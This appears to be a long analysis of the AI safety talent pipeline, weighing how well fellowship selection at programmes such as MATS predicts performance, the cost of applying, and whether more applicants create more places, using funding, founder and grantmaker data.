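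In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. They argue that a career is certain to remain at least as profitable as before if the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as the novice. If the best AI safety researchers are many times as productive as someone who can barely beat an AI agent, training people will still be profitable.

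The strongest objection to replacing juniors is that every senior person the field trains itself starts as a junior. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working alongside experts. When machines take over entry-level tasks, output rises immediately. But the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices learn from less skilled experts and later become worse mentors. Growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The opposite can also happen in the model, if automation saves the best experts so much time that they can take on more novices than before.

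In Ide's model, individual experts have too little reason to prevent this, because much of the benefit of training goes to other people later. Novices can't solve the problem by paying top experts to train them, because they have no money and can only offer to work for free. Some people in AI safety would do so, since 30% of the alumni in MATS's survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. Fellowships partly solve the problem because donors pay for the training, so fellows don't have to do menial work in return for it. But fellows still need some of a mentor's time, and a mentor who can hand experiments to an AI agent may be less willing to give it.

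Suppose mentors respond to AI by training half as many people, 0.6 a year each instead of 1.2. In the simple model with 100 mentors, growth would eventually fall from 17% a year to about 10%. The drop wouldn't show for the first three years, because people already in training would keep becoming mentors at the old rate. If organisations then realised they needed more mentors and went back to training as many people as before, the first of the extra trainees would take another three years to become mentors.

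## How well selection identifies the better candidates

The case for strong hires depends on programmes being able to recognise them. If a fellowship chose its fellows at random, they would on average be no better than the applicants it rejected, however much applicants differed in ability. Real selectors do better than chance, but they rely on forms, tests and short interviews, so the people they admit outperform the rejected applicants by less, on average, than their applications suggest.

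**Selection validity** is the correlation between candidates' scores in selection and their later performance. A validity of 0 means that the scores are useless, and a validity of 1 means that they predict performance perfectly. With scores and performance both in standard deviations, and a roughly straight-line relationship between them:

expected lead in performance = lead in score × selection validity

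In the earlier example of a programme with 2,200 applicants and 120 places, the average fellow scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than the highest-scoring applicant who was rejected. If scores predicted performance perfectly, the fellow would also perform 0.42 standard deviations better. At a validity of 0.5, the expected difference in performance falls to 0.21 standard deviations, and the fellow would do better work than the rejected applicant only about 57% of the time.

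Imperfect scoring also shrinks the gap in output. If output is log-normal with a sigma of 1, the 120 fellows would produce on average 67% more than the first person refused under perfect scoring, but only 26% more at a validity of 0.5. With a sigma of 0.4, the advantage falls from 20% to 9%.

### What MATS found in its own records

MATS's unsigned analysis of its application records also compares fellows' selection scores with their mentors' later ratings. The analysis covers cohorts 6 to 10, but the ratings stop at cohort 9 because cohort 10 (summer 2026) had only just started. Mentors rated each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and MATS averaged the four ratings.

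MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Among admitted fellows, however, coding scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows with both, so each correlation could be off by about 0.25 either way. But a strong positive relationship would probably have shown up in at least one of the three cohorts.

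Applicants had noticed that a good score wasn't enough. Yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 and got no offer from MATS, but knew people who had got in with 500 or even 480.

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education and experience. For cohorts 8 and 9, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The table shows how much of the variance in mentors' ratings these features explain together.

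| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

On its summary page, MATS puts the share explained at "at most ~25%", which doesn't fit the figures for cohorts 8 and 9.

The true shares are probably lower than the table suggests, because MATS tested its formula on the same people it used to fit it. With nine features and 55 people, even random numbers would explain about 17% of the variance. MATS seems to have used five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others. If so, the standard adjustment reduces the three shares to about zero, 23% and 12%. A share of 23% corresponds to a correlation of 0.48, and 12% to 0.34. Even these correlations depend on the best weights MATS could find with hindsight,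 whereas the selectors had to choose theirs in advance.

In summer 2026, MATS began grading applications with language models. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests a simple version of this on two earlier cohorts. A model counted how many skills each applicant had at a familiar, applied or expert level. These counts explained about 5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 16% to 18% for human reviewers' scores. The comparison isn't a fair test of the new system, which combines the same evidence into fuller scores that MATS hasn't tested on earlier cohorts, so nobody yet knows whether the new system is as good as the old one.

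### How good the ratings are

The ratings are a rough measure of performance. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variance in the four ratings. Mentors who rate a fellow highly on research execution also tend to rate that fellow highly on commitment to the mission. The four qualities may really go together, but the same pattern would appear if mentors formed a general impression of each fellow and based all four ratings on it, which psychologists call the halo effect.

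Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. These scores correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The plan scores also have almost no relationship with later publications.

A noisy measure of performance makes selection look worse than it is. If mentors' ratings correlate 0.7 with how good fellows' work really is, a selection score that correlates 0.5 with the real quality of the work will correlate only 0.35 with the ratings.

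MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports more encouraging AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But MATS again tested each formula on the people it was fitted to, as few as 21 in one cohort, so these figures are probably too high. For cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for publication record, so the result may mostly show that people who have published before tend to publish again.

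Mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6 to cohort 9, even though MATS added a central review for cohort 9. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* concludes that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the selection process does. The steady average is weak evidence for this, because a mentor who compares fellows with one another will give an average of about 7 whether or not the whole group has improved. Ratings were also less steady by another measure, since the share of fellows rated 8 or above rose from 22% in cohort 6 to 40% in cohort 9.

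### Range restriction

Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so nobody knows how the roughly 2,000 people it rejected in summer 2026 would have done. If most of them would have struggled, the selection process was valuable in a way that can't be seen in the ratings. Statisticians call this problem range restriction, because the people in the data have a narrower range of scores than the people who applied.

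Suppose a programme admits the top 5.45% of applicants by score alone. The standard deviation of the fellows' scores would then be only 38% of that for the whole pool. A correlation of 0.5 between score and performance among all applicants would fall to 0.21 among the fellows, and the score would explain about 4% of the variance in performance instead of 25%. Weak correlations among fellows are therefore compatible with fairly good selection.

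In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the total application score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether a mentor would rank an applicant, across everyone who applied to the empirical track in summer 2026. Among those who reached the third stage, the AUC was 0.68. Part of the difference is artificial, because most low scorers never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked.

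MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between applicants' application scores and their results on a five-hour engineering test. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly run one of the mentoring groups, set the test for some of that group's applicants, and 87 finished it. Range restriction also weakens this result, because all 87 had already passed several rounds. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26.

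The coding test results are also harder to interpret because weak coders usually get into MATS only if they have unusual strengths elsewhere. In cohort 8, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to the mission, with a correlation of −0.33 for both.

This can make a useful test look useless. Suppose that, among all applicants, the coding test correlates 0.2 with performance, and the overall score that decides admission correlates 0.5 with both the coding test and performance. If the programme admits 8% of applicants, the correlation between coding scores and performance among the fellows will be about zero. MATS's finding therefore suggests that the coding test had at least as much weight as it deserved, but it doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant. MATS recommends that its staff "drop or de-emphasize" the test, and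 the evidence for de-emphasizing it is stronger than the evidence for dropping it.

MATS also thinks that selectors can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". That may be right, but the ratings cover too few weak applicants to confirm the first claim.

Relying too much on the score can exclude applicants whom mentors want. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes rejecting roughly the bottom 30% to 40% of the third stage, on the grounds that almost none of them had a real chance. But counts on the same page show that 32 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked were in the bottom 30%, so a cutoff there would have removed about a quarter of them. The mentors may have seen strengths that the score missed, or they may have made mistakes. The ratings for cohort 10 should help settle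 this, though only for those who got in.

### Hiring in other fields

Psychologists have studied selection in many ordinary jobs, usually with far more people than MATS has. They often adjust their results upwards for range restriction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier researchers adjusted too much, and that the validity of most methods is 0.10 to 0.20 lower than previously thought.

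Their argument depends on how the employer chose its staff. If it hired the top half of applicants on the test under study, the spread of test scores falls to 60% of its original value, and a large adjustment is right. But many researchers give a new test to existing staff whom the employer chose another way. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread then usually falls by less than 10%, so a large adjustment exaggerates how good the test is. Range restriction therefore creates uncertainty about MATS's selection, but doesn't justify assuming that it works well.

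The table uses figures from Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, which compares the revised estimates with a well-known 1998 summary. The last column applies each method to the average fellow's 0.42 lead in score.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Expected lead in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
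| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers against fixed criteria. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. A programme that combines several methods can identify the better candidates more accurately than any one method, so an overall validity of 0.5 is plausible for a careful fellowship, though probably optimistic.

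These are averages, and results vary a lot between workplaces. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, urges employers to pay attention to this variation. The revised figure for structured interviews has a standard deviation of 0.19, so in about a third of settings the validity would be below 0.23 or above 0.61. A fellowship therefore can't infer from the average that its own interviews work.

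In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that train doctors to do research. None of the application metrics they tested predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did later, even in a comparison of the top and bottom fifths. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found little relationship between the criteria for choosing trainee emergency doctors and the trainees' first-year performance.

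Both studies suffer from range restriction, since only admitted people have results. This is less of a problem in one case closer to AI safety. A student effective altruism group at Yale interviewed applicants for its introductory programme, and according to *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, their scores didn't predict how engaged they later became. In two of the five rounds, the group interviewed 22 people and took most of them, so it could see how low scorers did. The numbers are tiny, though, and staying engaged with a student group isn't the same as doing good research.

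### Whether a larger pool is worth the time

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6 and 2,210 for cohort 10. Suppose applications to a programme with 120 places rise from 1,100 to 2,200, and the new applicants are as good as the rest. The average fellow's selection score rises from 1.71 standard deviations above the pool's average to 2.03, a gain of about 0.3. If the scores have a validity of 0.5, the fellows' average performance rises by about 0.15 standard deviations. If output is log-normal, this makes the fellows about 6% more productive with a sigma of 0.4 and 16% with a sigma of 1.

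A 12-week fellowship is about 480 hours of work. For 120 fellows, an improvement of 6% to 16% is worth about 3,700 to 9,400 extra hours of research.

The burden on applicants is of a similar size. Yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on mentor applications, two on the coding test and three on a work test. If everyone in the summer 2026 round had spent as long on each stage they reached, applicants would have spent about 22,000 hours in total, or 11 years of full-time work. The extra 1,100 applicants would account for about 11,000 of those hours if they got as far as everyone else, or 4,400 if they completed only the general form. Yeedrag may be more thorough than most, since MATS expects the general form to take only an hour or two.

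On these figures, the benefit during the fellowship roughly makes up for the time spent on the extra applications. But most fellows continue for another six to twelve months, and some stay in the field for years, so the total benefit is probably several times larger. A bigger pool therefore looks worthwhile if the newcomers are about as good as the people who would have applied anyway. If they are much weaker, the benefit falls towards zero, but they still spend just as many hours applying.

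Applicants put time into the selection process but mostly don't benefit from it. Once a language model grades the early stages, another thousand applications add very little work for the programme, so it has little reason to discourage them. The programme's most time-consuming work comes later. If it took half an hour to assess each of the 519 people whom MATS's mentors tested or interviewed in summer 2026, the mentors spent about 260 hours, and their time is scarcer than applicants' time.

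Some tests take up a lot of applicants' time for each place. The 87 people who finished the engineering test set by Anthropic and OpenAI spent a total of about 435 hours on it, and six of them got offers.

Programmes can save some of this time without predicting mentors' choices less well. About 400 applicants took a two-part test of research taste (judgement about which research is worth doing). In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding only the first part to the application score raised the AUC for predicting mentors' choices by 0.051, compared with 0.045 for the result of the whole test. MATS suggests cutting the second part.

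### Capping and sharing applications

A commenter under *80,000 Hours says we need more people* endorsed closing application rounds after a fixed number of applications, such as 70. Another argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best applicants would not be noticeably worse.

If a first-come cap cut applications to a tenth, the loss would be moderate for a single job. The best of 700 applicants typically scores about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the best of 70, which at a validity of 0.5 means performing a little under 0.4 standard deviations better. The loss would be severe for a large fellowship. With only 220 applicants for 120 places, the programme would have to accept more than half of them, and the average fellow would perform about 0.65 standard deviations worse than with 2,200 applicants. The cap would also favour people who hear about the round early and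 have time to apply at once. Telling applicants what successful candidates look like would be a better way to save time, because it would mostly put off people with little chance.

A shared application avoids repeated work without reducing the number of applicants. Reusing the MATS coding score and references for Astra saved yeedrag only two hours on the test, plus the trouble of arranging new references. Astra's own process still took 15.5 hours, including a seven-hour work test and a five-hour research assessment. Programmes would save applicants far more time by sharing these long tests than by sharing forms. The coding score that MATS and Astra share also didn't predict mentors' ratings at MATS.

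MATS works a bit like a shared application, since one form can lead to about 100 mentors. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 got their first choice of mentor and 66 got one of their top three. So applicants can often use a common process and still get a mentor they want.

The main risk is that every programme misjudges the same candidate. If five programmes assess a good researcher separately and each has a 30% chance of misjudging her, the chance that all five misjudge her is only 0.2%, provided their errors are independent. If they all rely on one shared score with the same error rate, that chance rises to 30%. Programmes could reduce this risk by sharing raw results, such as a candidate's code or research presentation, and judging them independently.

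### Lotteries and short trials

When selectors can't tell candidates apart, they could choose by lottery. Suppose a programme with 2,200 applicants admits the top 60 by score and fills the other 60 places by lottery from the next 120 people. At a validity of 0.5, the average fellow's performance would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations. Reviewers wouldn't have to make fine distinctions they are bad at, and the programme could compare the lottery's winners with its losers.

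A lottery makes less sense if mentors know something that the score leaves out. A mentor may want the one candidate who has already worked on her problem, and replacing that person with a randomly chosen candidate could waste months. The programme could let mentors veto candidates who wouldn't suit their project, then draw lots among the rest.

But people with nearly equal scores can perform very differently. At a validity of 0.5, performance among people with the same score has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 in the whole pool. A better test can detect some of this difference. For a programme with 1,100 applicants, raising validity from 0.50 to 0.59 would help as much as doubling the pool.

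A short paid trial is the most natural choice for a better test. Suppose that, instead of holding a lottery among the 120 people, the programme gives each of them one day of realistic research and picks the best 60. If the trial predicts the hidden part of their performance as well as work samples predict performance in ordinary jobs (0.33), those 60 fellows would perform about 0.23 better than 60 chosen by lot. Across the whole cohort, this is about 0.08 better than choosing by score alone, or half the gain from doubling the pool. At eight hours each, the trial would take applicants 960 hours instead of several thousand.

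Longer trials would probably predict performance better, but they require more supervision. A two-week trial for 180 people would take 360 person-weeks, a quarter of the 1,440 person-weeks in a 12-week fellowship for 120. It would also exclude many people with jobs or visa problems. Astra's five-hour research assessment, in which candidates form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a presentation, is a shorter compromise.

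## Whether more applicants lead to more places

Better selection changes who gets a place without changing the number of places. Displacement is complete only if that number stays the same when more people apply. If a fellowship would add ten places for every 100 more good applicants, each of those applicants adds a tenth of a place on average, so displacement is only partial.

### One more worker in an ordinary job market

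Textbook economics has a formula for the number of jobs that one more willing worker creates:

extra jobs = D ÷ (D + S)

D, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by 1%. S, the elasticity of supply, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when pay falls by 1%. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn uses the same fraction to work out how much of the gain from a new worker goes to workers rather than employers.

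Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs paying £40,000 a year, and D and S are both 1. If one more person wants to work there, pay falls until new jobs and departures together make room for her. This takes a fall of 0.05%, or £20 a year, after which employers want 0.05% more staff (half a job) and 0.05% of the existing workers leave (half a person).

| Case | D | S | Extra jobs | People displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
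| Fixed places | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal elasticities | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Very responsive demand | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

80,000 Hours explains that the fraction is an average. If 1,000 more workers would lead to 500 more jobs, each worker adds half a job in expectation. Most make no difference, because most employers wouldn't notice a £20 fall in pay, but a few cause an employer to hire someone extra.

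American mathematics in the 1990s shows what can happen when posts are limited. According to a 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30% of them settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive. More of them moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. The total output of the Americans already there shrank, but the newcomers' work offset the loss.

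This case differs from that of juniors competing for a fellowship because the newcomers were renowned researchers and the people they displaced already had jobs. Mathematicians also compete for journal space and unsolved problems, which may explain part of the effect.

For most jobs, nobody knows D and S well. For the supply of nurses to an individual hospital, 80,000 Hours cites one estimate of S between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one of 0.1. If D is 1, these estimates imply that one more nurse would add between 0.2 and 0.9 of a job. Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets in a comment on Kuhn's essay. 80,000 Hours guessed that charities were in the upper half, because people who badly want to work for a charity don't leave when pay falls a little.

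### Why AI safety fits the formula badly

In the formula, a surplus of workers lowers pay. Employers then hire more people and some workers go elsewhere, until everyone who wants a job at the going rate can get one.

That isn't happening in AI safety. MATS, for example, has raised its stipend despite the surge in applications. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. These organisations pay enough to attract the people they most want, and reject most of the other applicants.

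Lower pay wouldn't create many more places. Halving the stipend for 120 MATS fellows would save about $1.15 million, enough for stipends for another 120 people at the lower rate. But those people would still need housing, computing and, above all, mentors.

80,000 Hours uses garment factories with a binding minimum wage as an example of a job market where pay can't fall. One more person looking for work there makes the queue longer but adds no jobs. If AI safety worked like this, every applicant who got a place would displace someone who would otherwise have had it.

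But some employers don't decide on a number of posts in advance. Kuhn calls this "threshold hiring" and gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires as many qualified people as it can find. At such a firm, a qualified applicant adds a job and displaces nobody. The fellowships that leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard are similar.

The researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that the threshold would move. A firm hires anyone who makes it money, and the standard for doing so rises as more good people enter the industry. He therefore expected the result to be much closer to ordinary supply and demand. Something like this may have happened at MATS. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that its bar had risen with every programme for four years. If so, more good applicants led partly to better fellows rather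 than more of them. A commenter with long experience of assessing grants disagreed and thought the typical MATS participant had been getting worse.

### Why programmes have grown

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, MATS added 51 places while its applicants increased by 1,742. Even if the extra applicants caused all of the growth in places, each added only 0.03 of a place, or one place for every 34 applicants. Many of them were not serious candidates, though. In summer 2026, 36% of applicants reached the third stage. If the same share of the extra applicants was strong enough to get that far, each of those stronger applicants added at most 0.08 of a place.

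These figures leave out the third cohort that MATS now runs each year. MATS says this cohort is meant "to expand capacity for AI safety research and talent development", and doesn't mention the number of applicants. MATS was already turning away good people in winter 2023–24, so it didn't need more applicants to grow. Kidd reports that applications from would-be mentors are rising by 50% a year, but MATS rejects most of them. It could add places faster by accepting more mentors, if it thought they were good enough.

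Pivotal's growth is easier to attribute to having more applicants. It more than doubled its places between 2024 and 2025, and its impression is that the last person admitted was about as strong as before. We would expect this under threshold hiring, but also if a funder happened to offer more money while applications were rising.

Anthropic's fellowship already had far more applicants than places in autumn 2025, so its growth since then is probably due more to funding and mentors than to applicant numbers. Anthropic itself funds the programme and has brought in mentors from a wider range of research areas. It also hires many of its fellows, which gives it another reason to expand.

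OpenAI announced its fellowship as a pilot before anyone could apply, so it can't have been created in response to its own applicants. The large numbers of applicants to other fellowships may have reassured the company that it would have plenty of good candidates, but its stated reasons are to support independent research and develop new talent.

The best evidence that more applicants can lead to more places comes from Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones also rose, though more slowly. It says it had to hold workshops more often because there were so many highly qualified applicants, with six planned between June and November for about 30 people each.

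That makes about 180 workshop places, some of which exist because good people applied, though a short workshop is very different from a job.

Kairos has also raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It had three employees in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. Its reasons for expanding include more available funding, greater confidence in its ability to run ambitious projects, and a belief that the field is short of generalists. It also now expects its most promising participants to take five to nine months to contribute, rather than the one to three years it used to estimate. Good juniors may therefore create places for later ones by showing funders that trainees can contribute quickly.

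The same events also attract both applicants and money. Many of SPAR's applicants said they had become interested because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, or because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Rapid progress in AI has led funders to give more, too. Applications and places would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

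### Where the money is coming from

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

It gives two main reasons for this: AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of donations from new sources and wants organisations to be big enough to use them well. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so it can do more with money now than with the same amount in two years. Coefficient Giving does not cite a surplus of applicants as a reason, and says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

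Other funders are growing too. The table combines Coefficient Giving's own figures with estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Even so, funding has probably grown much faster than the number of places at any of the older fellowships.

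Staff at AI companies may add much more funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and that all seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A stock-market listing would make it easier to turn those pledges into cash. But donors may prefer other causes, and Coefficient Giving doesn't know how much money will arrive or when.

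Three times as much money won't pay for three times as many junior places, because some of it goes on computing and higher salaries, and much of it goes to organisations with experienced leaders. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. These organisations will create posts, but beginners can fill only some of them.

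### Founders who create posts

Kidd argues that the field should encourage more people to become founders, because someone who starts an organisation creates posts instead of competing for one. He estimates that the number of people doing AI safety research grows by 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by more than 50%. He thinks the field gives researchers more status than founders, and that funders have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. Kidd describes the essay as a lot of "hot takes" and admits to a conflict of interest as a founder.

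An earlier forum post, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argues that the field would lose little even if more than half of new organisations failed, because many of the people they hired would otherwise have been unable to contribute, and some might have gone to work on making AI more powerful.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organisations. As a rough illustration, suppose ten of every 100 fellows become founders, work in pairs and start five organisations. If half of these fail and the rest employ ten people each, they create 25 jobs, or a quarter of a job per fellow. That would offset a good part of the displacement caused by the fellows taking their places.

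This figure is an average across fellows, though, and the last person admitted may be no more likely to start an organisation than the person she displaced. Żurek is also less optimistic about survival. She guesses that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few of those have much impact. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. The field may have enough founders but give them too little support.

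New organisations also need money and senior staff that existing ones could use. Suppose a founder hires five experienced researchers and 15 juniors. If each of the five would otherwise have supervised three juniors elsewhere in the field, the field has gained no junior places. If two of the five came from outside the field, it has gained six. A new organisation also adds much more to the total if its funder would otherwise have left the money unspent than if the grant would have let an existing group expand.

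A shortage of senior staff currently looks like a more serious problem than a shortage of money, because Coefficient Giving has more money than time to spend it well. Its Project Tailwind looks for people who could start ambitious safety organisations, and Coefficient Giving thinks many of them now work at leading AI companies. Recruiting an engineer who builds commercial products would bring someone new into the field, but recruiting the head of a company's safety team might eliminate as many junior places there as the new organisation creates.

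Kidd's critics question whether absorbing more people requires founders. One pointed out that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already take on a lot of talent. This commenter also expected many young founders to end up selling training tasks to AI companies, which might make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such businesses that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. The commenter replied that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, so more such businesses would follow.

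### Too few people to give the money away

Most new posts need a grant, which a grantmaker has to approve. In spring 2026, a manager at Coefficient Giving appealed for applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to employ dozens or hundreds of people. The organisation often hires fewer people than it planned to in a round, and when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the post often goes unfilled instead of going to a slightly weaker candidate.

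A person who takes one of these jobs may therefore displace nobody and create many posts for others. But not all of those posts are due to her. According to the appeal, the money would usually go unspent for another year without her, so much of her effect is to create the posts sooner.

The funders in the bulletin together have about 110 staff working on AI safety. If they give away $1.8 billion in 2026, that is about $16 million per staff member. Coefficient Giving has tried to speed up its grantmaking by requiring fewer people to approve a grant. It approved an initial $10 million for a new institute, intended to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, only 12 days after first discussing the idea.

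Finding founders takes much more time than responding to applications. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for founders. According to a footnote to the appeal, founders are scarce too, but grantmakers can find more of them if they have time to search outside their own networks.

A commenter who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund wasn't convinced. These grantmakers spend a month or two directing millions of dollars to organisations that look good and underfunded. The commenter named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply fund them.

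The manager gave several reasons why good organisations might still want money. Some are trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and some would use the extra money in ways that fall below its standard. Others are waiting because Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to assess them. Only the last reason is evidence of a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more grantmakers would create posts at the organisations waiting to be assessed, but wouldn't help those that Coefficient Giving has already decided not to fund further.

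It is also unclear how much juniors can help. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that it is hard to get hired without a strong combination of professional experience and knowledge of the field, and that there is no well-developed route into grantmaking. One possible route is MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship placement in which juniors help investigate grants and plan new organisations.

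The manager named four colleagues the team had hired straight from university or around graduate school, and said all of them had directed a lot of money within 18 months. Another commenter noted that the four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. The manager said that even with candidates like these, the team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced people to manage them.

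## What happens to the people who are turned away

When one applicant displaces another, the loss to the field depends on what the displaced person does next. She may take a different position that would have gone to a third person, who then has to look elsewhere. This continues until someone either fills a position that would have stayed empty or leaves the field.

### Where the chain ends

Suppose Maya is thinking of moving into AI safety from a job that doesn't contribute to it. If she stays, Tom will get a fellowship, Priya will get a research job, and a post at a small policy institute will stay unfilled.

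If Maya moves, she gets the fellowship and does work worth 10 units a year, where Tom would have done 8. Tom takes the research job instead and produces 7 units, where Priya would have produced 6. Priya then has to find something else.

| What Priya does | Total if Maya moves | Total if she doesn't | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the empty post and produces 5 | 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 |
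| Leaves for an ordinary software job | 10 + 7 = 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Takes a job making AI more powerful, which does harm worth 4 | 10 + 7 − 4 = 13 | 14 | −1 |

In every row, 3 units of the gain come from having a slightly better person in each of the first two posts. The rest depends on Priya, whom Maya may never have heard of. If all three were equally good at every job, those 3 units would disappear and the whole gain would come from what Priya did at the end of the chain. Tom's new job therefore doesn't show that his rejection did the field no harm.

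Real chains can be longer. Suppose that of every ten displaced people, one fills a post that would have stayed empty, three leave the field, and six displace someone else. One chain in four then ends with an extra post filled, because 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. If programmes halved the number who leave by helping people keep looking, the share would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 40%. But this works only if there are still empty posts that these people can fill, and otherwise it just makes the chain longer.

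### Trying again

Many rejected applicants apply to the same programme again. According to MATS, returning applicants do better than first-time ones, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. Among people who reach the third stage, where mentors choose, the gap is much smaller.

Returning applicants may have become better researchers since they last applied. Alternatively, perhaps only the stronger applicants reapply, or people learn how to fill in the form. The small gap between returning and first-time applicants at the third stage fits the last explanation quite well, but it would also appear if the early stages had already removed the weaker first-timers. MATS can't yet tell these explanations apart, and its analysis recommends recording when each returning applicant last applied and how far they got.

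Reapplying can help a lot even if an applicant doesn't improve. Someone with a 20% chance in each round has a 49% chance of getting in at least once in three rounds (1 − 0.8³). MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a rejection may mean a delay of a few months. But reapplying doesn't add places, so an applicant who eventually gets in keeps someone else out.

Nobody knows how many rejected applicants give up on AI safety. A commenter under *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, a forum post, argued that employers with 300 to 500 applicants per opening must reject many who are about as good as the person they hire, and that some of these people eventually work in other fields because they need a job. This is plausible, but it is one person's impression.

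### What rejection letters tell people to do

The 2026 forum post that separates near misses from other rejected applicants also looks at how programmes treat them. Its author collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and used Claude to look for common features.

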